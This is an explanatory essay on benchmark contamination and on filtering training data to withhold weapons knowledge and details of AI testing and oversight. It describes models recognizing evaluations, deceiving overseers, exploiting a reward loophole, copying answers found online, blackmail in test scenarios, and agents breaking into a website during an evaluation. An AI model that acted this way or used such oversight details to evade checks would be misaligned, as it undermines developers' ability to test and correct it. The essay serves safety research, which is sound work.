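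OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It published examples of contamination but no overall rate, so readers can't tell from the audit how many points of any model's score came from leaked answers.

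The same audit also found a problem unrelated to training data. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features that weren't in it. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were therefore flawed, so a model that had never trained on the answers might struggle to score much above 84%, and the best reported score was 80.9%.

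Contamination raises scores, partly by helping models pass flawed tests that would otherwise lower them. A model that remembers the original fix knows the function name that the test requires, even if the task doesn't give it. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but it later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

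### Private tests

Developers don't need to filter out test questions that nobody has published. OpenAI now favours tests like GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This takes much more work than collecting problems from the web.

Private questions can still leak when they are used. To test commercial models, Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the companies that ran them. They believed companies don't usually train on such data, but held back a few extra questions in case this was wrong. A developer can also overfit to a private test without reading it, by scoring many versions of a model and keeping whichever does best. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks and tests, which they couldn't have done with a test that its owner kept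 secret.

### Why safety evaluations suffer more

The effect of contamination on a safety evaluation depends on what the evaluation tests. A model that has memorized the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, so the developer takes unnecessary precautions. Memorizing the expected answers to a test of behaviour makes a model look safer than it is.

Tests of behaviour are also easier to spoil than tests of ability. A mathematics test measures whether a model can find the right answer, but when evaluators test whether an assistant will blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, the right answer is obvious, and they want to find out what the model will do when it has a reason to do something else. A model trained on articles about the test can learn to refuse in that scenario and still behave badly in one that nobody has written about. If the training has improved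 its behaviour everywhere, the passing score is correct, but evaluators can't tell from the published scenario which of these has happened.

This argument rests on how such tests work, not on a measured effect, but safety tests often have so few scenarios that losing one matters. According to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of one suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model showed signs of recognizing it as a test. The suite had many variants of only three scenarios. If discussion of one scenario entered the training data, about a third of such a suite could become useless.

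### The case for practice

A filter that removed everything resembling a test would cause a different error. A model trained on the rest might know a lot of chemistry but do badly on a chemistry exam because it had rarely seen multiple-choice questions, so its score would be too low.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by comparing 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to describe adding instructions and exam-style questions to pretraining data. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems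 for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point.

Equal scores after practice don't prove that the older models already had the ability, since 600,000 mathematics problems teach mathematics as well as the format. The evidence for MMLU is stronger because the researchers could also change the format without any training. When they scored each model by which answer it gave the highest probability, without listing the options, the newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in the original format but led by more than 11 points once the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

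Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

A training example is leakage rather than practice if learning to solve it is enough to solve a particular test question. Spiesberger and colleagues use roughly this rule to identify duplicates. The rule counts a translated test question as leakage and questions from another chemistry exam as practice.

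Their experiments show that the boundary isn't always clear. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, along with worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not trained on. When rewritten questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, which the researchers estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Memorized answers can't explain a gain on unseen questions, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, so the model seems to have become better at MuSR in particular. The comparison for MuSR is weak, however, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark.

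Developers can therefore also check whether training on the material helps on other tests of the same skill. The multiple-choice practice for MMLU also removed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag, so developers can keep such material and remove the test questions, their paraphrases and their solutions.

### Looking up the answers

Filtering training data doesn't affect what a model reads during a test. An agent with web access can find the benchmark online and copy the answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues call this search-time contamination. In their 2025 paper, *Search-Time Data Contamination*, agents found the labelled answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3% of the questions in three common benchmarks. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site.

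Blocking one site isn't enough, because exam questions also circulate on forums and revision sites. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, one agent found explicit answers for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% just after.

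Finding answers doesn't always raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from a very hard benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. That figure looks too high for copied answers alone, because the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the questions, which could add 2 points at most. The rest may be because the groups of questions they compared differed in difficulty.

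Restricting the search does not always keep answers out. Valyu, an agent that seems to draw on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark built from PubMed articles. Date filters also let answers through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues asked a model to forecast events that had already happened, using only pages that Google or DuckDuckGo dated to before the outcome. The pages directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The model's Brier score, an error measure on which lower is better, was 0.10 with leaked pages. Without them it was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question.

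Models can also answer questions on a search test from memory. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well agents find obscure facts online, but The Decoder reports that nine models answered between 11% and 44.5% of its questions without web access. On *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer version built to prevent this, all nine scored below 2% without web access.

Wang and colleagues recommend running every agent in a sandbox with the same fixed collection of documents and publishing each agent's searches so that others can check for copied answers. The sandbox makes comparisons fairer, but it tests agents on a smaller and tidier web than the one people will use them on.

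## Details of the system's own runtime environment

A model can pass a safety test without having memorized any answers if it recognizes that it is being tested. It might work this out from what it knows about its runtime environment, meaning where and how it runs, how its developers test it, and how they monitor it in use. Researchers and developers discuss these details in papers, code, blog posts and forum threads, and much of that text ends up in training data.

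An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, needs some of these facts to do its job. One that fixes bugs for a company, for example, needs to know its role, today's date, which tools it has and which files it may change. The developer can put these facts in the prompt, where they will be current, whereas training text describes the tools and dates of months or years ago. The agent also needs a general understanding of servers, logs and permissions. It doesn't need to know which mistakes reviewers tend to miss, what a monitoring program looks for, or how evaluators make an invented scenario look real. These details wouldn't make it better at fixing bugs, and an agent that wasn't working as intended could use them to hide the problem.

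Other facts could help an agent both do its work and misbehave undetected. An agent that knows a colleague will review its changes can write clearer notes for that colleague, but it could also behave well only when it expects a review. A developer deciding what to withhold would have to estimate how much worse the agent's work gets without each fact.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls the full form of this knowledge situational awareness. A model has it if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like itself, can recognize which of these stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with an actor who has lost his memory and reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't take it until he realizes that he may be Brad Pitt. Filtering mainly affects the first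 condition. During post-training, when developers reward accurate statements about what a model is, the model can still learn that the facts apply to it.

### The argument for withholding

The argument's three main premises are that strategic misbehaviour requires knowledge of one's situation, that training text can supply that knowledge, and that a model without it is easier to test and oversee. It also assumes that removing the text has few downsides.

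*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a blog post, supports the first premise by listing what a model would have to know to deceive its overseers reliably. It would have to know that its goals differ from theirs and that they would probably shut it down if they found out. It would also need to know what behaviour they hope to see, that it is probably being tested now, and how to tell when it no longer is. If they inspect its internal workings, it would need a rough idea of how they do so. The post argues that the model would have to get all this right the first time, because one failure could expose it.

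A filter can't remove everything on this list of what a model needs for planned deception. Post-training teaches a model what good behaviour looks like, and many novels teach that liars do better if nobody catches them. A filter could remove the specifics of testing and oversight. If the list is right, that could be enough to prevent planned deception, since the model needs every item. But a model that takes harmful shortcuts because its training rewarded shortcuts needs no knowledge of its overseers, so this filter wouldn't stop it.

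### Learning from a description

The second premise is not obvious, because a paper describing a safety test looks nothing like the test itself, and the test's prompt won't mention the paper. To benefit from the paper, the model has to connect the two without help. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training that are not stated in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The training text described this habit but gave no examples. The researchers then gave the model a question in English, asked for Pangolin's reply, and counted an answer in German as correct.

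Training GPT-3 on 300 copies of each description didn't work. It got at most 6% right across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to errors in the automatic grading. Training on 300 different paraphrases instead raised its score to 17%. Paraphrases are also closer to real training data, because people describe real tests in many different ways on the web. The task was harder when the model had to combine two documents. When the prompt named only the company that made Pangolin, and a separate document linked the two, the best model scored 9%. Larger models generally did better on both versions of the task.

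Another of their experiments comes close to a direct test of filtering. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone, plus 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model that had trained on all the chatbot descriptions soon found this loophole. After 500 steps it wrote 88% of its reviews in German, and its average reward reached 9.2. The researchers trained a second model the same way but left out the descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than a tenth of the text. It never found the loophole, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. By the end of training, the first model tended to keep answering in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the habit no longer depended on the description. Filtering would therefore have to happen before reinforcement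 learning.

These were small experiments on models that are now old. The chatbot descriptions dominated a small fine-tuning set, while a description of a real safety test is one document among billions. The models also already knew German, so they only had to learn when to use it.

Later studies have found other forms of out-of-context reasoning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes a study by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state that it writes insecure code, though no training text described this behavior. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain data they meet later. In principle, a model could read about a type of test in pretraining and then infer from its post-training tasks that it is taking one.

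Anthropic's withheld results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that models recognize some tests, but the results don't show why. The model may have learned about such tests from its training text, or the scenario may have looked artificial. Filtering could help with the first cause, but only more realistic tests would help with the second.

### What a filter would remove

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes removing whole forums devoted to AI safety, along with machine-learning preprints, which its author guesses would catch about 80% of the relevant text. One commenter called this too crude and suggested having a language model search for narrow topics instead, such as how developers will test AI systems for deception. A broad filter would also remove stories and essays about misbehaving AI, which may affect how a model behaves as well as what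 it knows.

A narrower filter seems to be workable. Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, worked with Spencer Kitts, Cameron Tice and Alek Westover to pretrain models with and without text about strategies for subverting oversight and defences against them. The filtered models knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. Westover, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had taken up the subject in 2025 in *What training data should developers filter to reduce risk from misaligned AI?*

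Withholding these documents should remove less useful knowledge than withholding biology. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has written that filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons because it would have removed too much useful science, but that the balance could be quite different for misalignment. One of his examples was papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it works against its developers. A hospital or school loses little if its assistant has never read these papers.

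How much filtering harms a coding agent depends on what it removes. O'Brien notes that many proposals for controlling AI rely on computer security, so a model that knew less about attacking computers would be easier to control. He thinks it may be hard to remove that knowledge without making the model worse at ordinary software engineering, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

The third premise, that a model without this knowledge is easier to test and oversee, has the least evidence. The experiment with filtered models measured only what they knew. To test the premise, researchers would need to take two models with the same harmful tendency, one filtered and one not, and compare how often evaluators noticed it. The film-review experiment gives the premise some support, since the model without the description never exploited the flaw in its reward, but no evaluators were trying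 to detect exploitation.

### Working it out from hints

Even after a filter removes explicit statements of a fact, a model may be able to infer the fact from the remaining text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities new labels, so that Paris, for example, became City 50337. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a relabelled city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. One such distance places the unknown city on a large circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which point is correct.

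When the researchers then asked which city the label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without written reasoning and with none of the distances in its prompt. It could also use the answer to pick out a food common in the city, giving the right food a probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. In another task, models trained only on the results of coin flips had to tell whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, and the researchers could identify the right coin from the answers of 22 out of 24 models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

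Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of that time were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so that judgment is now much less reassuring. Two features of the experiment still limit what it shows. The model had about 5,000 statements for each city, all on the same narrow subject, whereas hints about a monitoring system would be rare and scattered. It also already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. A model that had never seen a description of a testing method would have to invent the method before it could suspect that someone was using it.

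In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a commenter replying to O'Brien raised a more general objection to his biology filter. The commenter argued that ordinary text contains "shadows" of the removed knowledge, and that a model can reconstruct that knowledge using the same reasoning ability that makes it useful. This objection also applies to details of a model's runtime environment. Owain Evans, who worked on both the chatbot and the city experiments, concluded from related work that checking training examples one at a time for harmful content isn't enough, because a model can combine clues that are harmless individually, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him.

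Experiments on other subjects partly answer this objection. Rathi and Radford found that their medical filter became more effective as models grew, whereas it would have become less effective if larger models simply filled in the gaps. Marosi and Antal measured how much the rest of the training data helped models respond to check in chess. As the models improved, this contribution fell from about 15% to about 1.5% of what examples of responding to check added, so models trained without those examples fell further behind.

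But the chess models had still learned something about check, which helps explain why they needed so little text to catch up once Marosi and Antal restored the training signal. Learning an artificial rule of equal difficulty from the same starting points took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens. Both studies also used models far smaller than today's best, which can also fill gaps by reasoning at length before they answer.

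Filtering is most useful for arbitrary details that a model can't work out by reasoning. For example, a model can infer that a careful developer probably monitors it, but it can't deduce which of several possible checks the developer chose.

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* also raises the possibility of adding plausible but subtly wrong text to mislead a misaligned model. Such text would also mislead users who ask about AI safety, and the model might learn to discount it. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two invented news sources that gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, along with further descriptions that matched one source 75% of the time. For chatbots described only in the two sources, the model gave the more reliable source's version 92% of the time.

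### Looking it up at work

An agent with a web browser and file access can look up what the filter removed. This is a serious weakness when filtering weapons knowledge, because a person who wants a recipe will let the model search for one. It matters less for details of the runtime environment, because a model that meant to misbehave unnoticed would have to look up its overseers' methods on a system they control. Its searches and opened files can be logged, whereas recalling a fact from training leaves no such record. Berglund and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning, which people can monitor much more easily when the model writes it down.

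This reply assumes that someone checks the logs and that the developer can keep the most sensitive documents out of reach. The experiments on search during evaluations cast doubt on the second assumption, since answers got past both blocked sites and date filters. Some agents also need the documents for their work. For example, a developer can't easily hide the design of a monitoring program from the agent that maintains it.

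Models may find it harder to combine scattered hints from a prompt than from training data. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training statements into GPT-3.5's prompt, the model essentially failed to identify the cities. But they didn't let it reason in writing, which a current agent would do, and GPT-4 did better in early trials. An agent that finds an explicit description of its runtime environment doesn't need to infer anything.

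### Models that help with safety research

Many developers hope that models will help with safety research, but a model that knows nothing about oversight can't do much to improve it. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes that developers can add this knowledge later. They would filter the pretraining data, test the resulting model, and only then fine-tune a copy on safety research under close supervision. They would still withhold some material from the copy, such as the exact procedures for testing it. The chess results suggest that the fine-tuning wouldn't need much data.

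With this plan, the developer can test the model before training it on how the tests work. However, the copies with the most information about oversight would be working on that oversight inside the company, where deception could do the most damage. The developer would have to rely on tests of the filtered model, even though fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. Limiting the fine-tuned copies to a few research teams would still keep the information out of the much larger number of copies used for everything else.

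### Incident reports

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and detailed public reports on the incident followed. O'Brien points out that future models will train on these post-mortems and the discussion around them unless developers filter them out. He adds that it is unclear how much this would help a misaligned model. But a good report explains what went wrong and how investigators established it, because other developers need to know this to prevent a repeat.

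One alternative is to publish less. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends that people who think of a new way AI could cause harm tell only those who can act on it, partly because public posts end up in training sets. It concedes that this would make it harder for researchers outside the major laboratories to work on the most serious risks, and that private discussions would lack other people's ideas. Secrecy would do even more harm after an incident that has already affected another company, since customers and regulators also want to know what happened.

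Filtering lets investigators publish a full report while developers leave it out of training, but each developer has to filter it separately. A canary string would mark the report, but developers would have to search by subject for news stories and forum threads about it.

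## Removing dangerous technical knowledge

The case for filtering out weapons knowledge is strongest for open-weight models, because users can train away the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could undo earlier safeguards designed to last, and needed at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the model's parameters). The developer cannot fix or withdraw copies that people already have.

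An attacker can't recover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data would also protect a hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's servers, if someone got past its other safeguards or stole its parameters. How well filtering works in practice depends on how cleanly a filter can separate dangerous knowledge from useful science, how hard it is to teach the model that knowledge later, and whether the model can look up what it doesn't know.

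### The Deep Ignorance models

*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised in 2026, is the most detailed public test of this argument. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The main models differed only in what the filters had removed and what replaced it, so any difference in their knowledge should come from the filtering. Few outside groups can afford such a comparison, as the compute contract for the project's pretraining was worth $476,000.

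The stricter of the two main filters used only the blocklist and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The looser filter treated the pretraining data the same way but sent flagged midtraining documents to the classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Building and running the looser filter added 0.61% to the compute used for training.

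To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover facts that someone working on a biological weapon would need but that are harmless in themselves, so the score is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Clues in the answer options can also inflate the score. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, but always picking the longest one gives 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they were shown the options without the questions.

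O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three of those models had answered correctly without seeing the questions, which left 868. They also made a version that doesn't show the model the answer options. Instead, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and mark the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
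|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the answer options were hidden, but scored 9 or 10 points above it when the options were shown, at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. They may still have learned some of the material, or they may have ruled out implausible options, which takes much less knowledge.

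Filtering hardly lowered scores on general benchmarks. The average rose with the looser filter, but nearly all of the increase came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers gave the models extra training on multiple-choice questions, so the increase is weak evidence that filtering helps.

The researchers used that practice to check whether the filtered models were just less used to the exam format. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 documents containing multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio and the gap between them stayed the same, so a lack of knowledge better explains the filtered model's lower score.

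All of these models were weak for their size because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger open model from Meta, scores 72%. If a model learns more from the same documents, filtering them out keeps more knowledge from it, but the model may also learn more from the traces that the filter misses.

### Putting the knowledge back

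O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected for their relevance to the test. After 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the original unfiltered model.

For comparison, the researchers tried circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Before an attack, it worked about as well as filtering. A small amount of fine-tuning returned the model's score to the level of the unfiltered model. The score recovered even when the fine-tuning used Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, while the filtered models learned no more of the target biology from those articles. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident.

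But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what these models trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 at current prices, and conclude that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100. That may be slightly too low, since the filtered models hadn't fully caught up when the run ended, but the difference hardly matters. Someone who can pay for 10,000 steps can usually pay for twice as many, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that the extra steps would cost very little.

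They defend filtering instead on the grounds that an attacker needs a large collection of relevant, accurate documents and enough knowledge to recognize them. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and its creators deliberately avoided truly hazardous material. That sum also covered exam questions and work on other subjects, so it overstates the cost of a biology collection alone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest tens of thousands of dollars for such a collection and say that nobody has studied how its quality affects the attack. In its own summary, EleutherAI is careful to claim tamper resistance rather than robustness, and hopes this is enough against people who have little data.

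A smaller experiment suggests that filtering is much less effective. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) chose medicine as the knowledge to remove, as Rathi and Radford did. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on educational web text, leaving out the most medical fifth of it. They then measured how much medical text a filtered model had to train on before it could predict unseen biomedical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, or 0.0005% of its pretraining data.

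The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap between 100,000 tokens and more than 300 million. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but it has to learn a particular fact to answer an exam question. The exam measure seems closer to what a weapons developer would need, though neither measure tests whether the model could help with practical work.

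Glarou and Jaggi mainly propose using the removed documents instead of throwing them away. At every fiftieth step of pretraining, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical text. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying ordinary unlearning to a filtered model after pretraining raised the requirement only to 0.15 million. The advantage over filtering alone grew with size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, and the models lost little of their general ability. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining, so an attacker with suitable text would still need little compute to restore what filtering removed.

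O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by adding false documents to midtraining. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false content, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than one that lacked the knowledge. They found no convincing benefit, and on several tests the false documents raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick out plausible answers. This result also counts against adding subtly wrong descriptions of a model's runtime environment to protect the real details.

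### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt contained the answer, because it disrupts a model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. Models with this safeguard still failed many of the questions. Circuit breaking resists fine-tuning poorly, but filtering resists it better, so combining the two could cover a weakness of each. However, none of the safeguards, including the combination, worked once the researchers had both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

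An agent with a search tool can find such papers, but O'Brien and colleagues reply that its user could have found them too, so the agent adds little. This is true of an agent that only fetches documents, but one that also explains them, reconciles their differences and works out why an experiment failed could be far more useful than a search engine.

The open-book test doesn't show whether a filtered model can do any of that. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract, so a high score shows that a filtered model can find a stated fact in a short passage. Experts rely on a lot of background knowledge when they read a paper in their field, and a filtered model would lack some of it. This gap could explain the unfiltered model's slight lead on the open-book questions. The lead could be larger on harder tasks, but a model that can search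 for the paper can also look up the background knowledge it lacks.

For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. A developer could give registered biologists access to a database of restricted papers and give everyone else the filtered model alone. The developer would not have to train a second model, but would still need to check who was using the database and what they did with it.

### Anthropic's 33%

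In the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

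The team first compared several ways of detecting harmful documents. It had no labelled examples, so it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate some. The standard model answered harmless science questions from MMLU, and a version without refusal training answered harmful questions from WMDP. The best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

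Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried filtering with the small model first and using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check. Models trained on the resulting data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small model alone worked better. Chen and colleagues think the invented documents may have been too unlike real web pages, which would make the F1 scores a poor guide to how the detectors would work on the actual corpus. Developers who choose a filter by its score on a test set could make the same mistake and discover it only after training a model.

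With the small model as the filter, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic's summary calls this a 33% reduction relative to the random baseline. A reader could easily take that to mean that accuracy fell by a third, but the calculation counts only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

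The filtered model lost about a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Comparing against guessing is reasonable, since a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. But the reduction is one small number divided by another, so it is sensitive to errors in the scores. It would be 25% if both scores were at the unfavourable ends of their stated margins, and 41% if both were at the favourable ends.

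The same calculation makes the two experiments look more alike. On the full WMDP-Bio test, the looser *Deep Ignorance* filter lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 41.2%, which removed 42% of the lead over guessing. The comparison is rough because the tests weren't identical and Anthropic's unfiltered model was much closer to chance. But in both experiments, a filter that barely affected general benchmarks left more than half of the measured lead over guessing when the model could see the answer options.

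Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose or code. Mathematics results rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt would restore the lost knowledge, and listed both as future work.

### Wei's objection and O'Brien's reply

Anthropic didn't end up relying on filtering for this purpose. Jerry Wei, an Anthropic employee, explained why in a post on X, which a reader copied to a forum. The post probably dates from early 2026, since O'Brien's reply refers to *Deep Ignorance* as last year's paper. It is one employee's summary and contains no data.

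Wei wrote that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and that removing more had mixed results. He thought further research could have improved those results, but probably only by taking out a very broad range of biology and chemistry. It wasn't clear to Anthropic that the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to medicine and other life sciences. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, but didn't get enough assurance from it. The company preferred classifiers that scan a deployed model's conversations, because it could update them when someone found a new jailbreak.

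O'Brien, replying on the forum in a personal capacity, said such accounts were useful but people shouldn't change their minds about filtering without seeing the evidence. Wei hadn't said how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, how sophisticated the filters were, or whether the tests were exam questions or practical tasks designed by experts. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run the broad version or extrapolated from simpler experiments.

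He also asked what had replaced the removed documents. In his own experiments, replacing the flagged text with general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge, and the models' scores on MMLU's biology questions held up. If Anthropic had filled the gap with ordinary web pages, or hadn't retrained its models on safe biology afterwards, it might have overestimated that damage.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a broad filter. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8% of all pretraining documents, which is broad by most standards. O'Brien's results are therefore consistent with Wei's claim that narrow filtering does little, but they suggest that broad filtering harms a model less than Wei thinks, at least on the tests O'Brien and colleagues used.

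Those tests are a weak point in the reply. To measure knowledge of harmless biology, the researchers used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions and left out its virology and medical genetics questions because they overlapped too much with the knowledge being filtered out. That is a reasonable way to check whether a filter spares ordinary biology, but Wei was worried about scientists, who need material closely related to what is removed. A model could pass a college exam and still be of little use to a virologist. Neither side has published a test of filtered models on real life-science research.

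Filtering out one subject can also weaken a model in related ones. Glarou and Jaggi's medicine filter reduced the billion-parameter model's performance on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones, and barely affected other subjects. Medicine is a far larger part of biology than weapons research is, so a weapons filter should do less damage overall, but the loss would fall on the fields closest to weapons research.

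*Deep Ignorance* removed some text that was irrelevant to dangerous knowledge. The samples that O'Brien and colleagues examined include a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. A better classifier would keep these, and the researchers regard improving it as an ordinary engineering problem. Samples such as a study of patients with hepatitis B and an article on combining antibiotics to treat resistant infections are harder to deal with, because knowing how viruses and bacteria cause disease helps people both treat infections and misuse pathogens. People have to decide whether to remove such papers, and a better classifier can only apply that decision more accurately.

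Rathi and Radford found the same trade-off with poor classifiers. When they deliberately corrupted some of the labels in their medical experiments, even a small increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly make up for this by removing more text, which worked better in larger models, but they also lost more of the knowledge they wanted to keep.

Another commenter on the forum generalized Wei's point about tools. Even with a perfect filter, an agent could look up the missing knowledge, so the developer would need to train it not to or monitor what it does. A developer that can do either reliably doesn't need the filter. But no developer can do either perfectly, and a filter might still help when a monitor fails. A user who gets past a classifier for one conversation has less to gain from a model that must search for the missing knowledge, and the searches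 give the developer another chance to notice.

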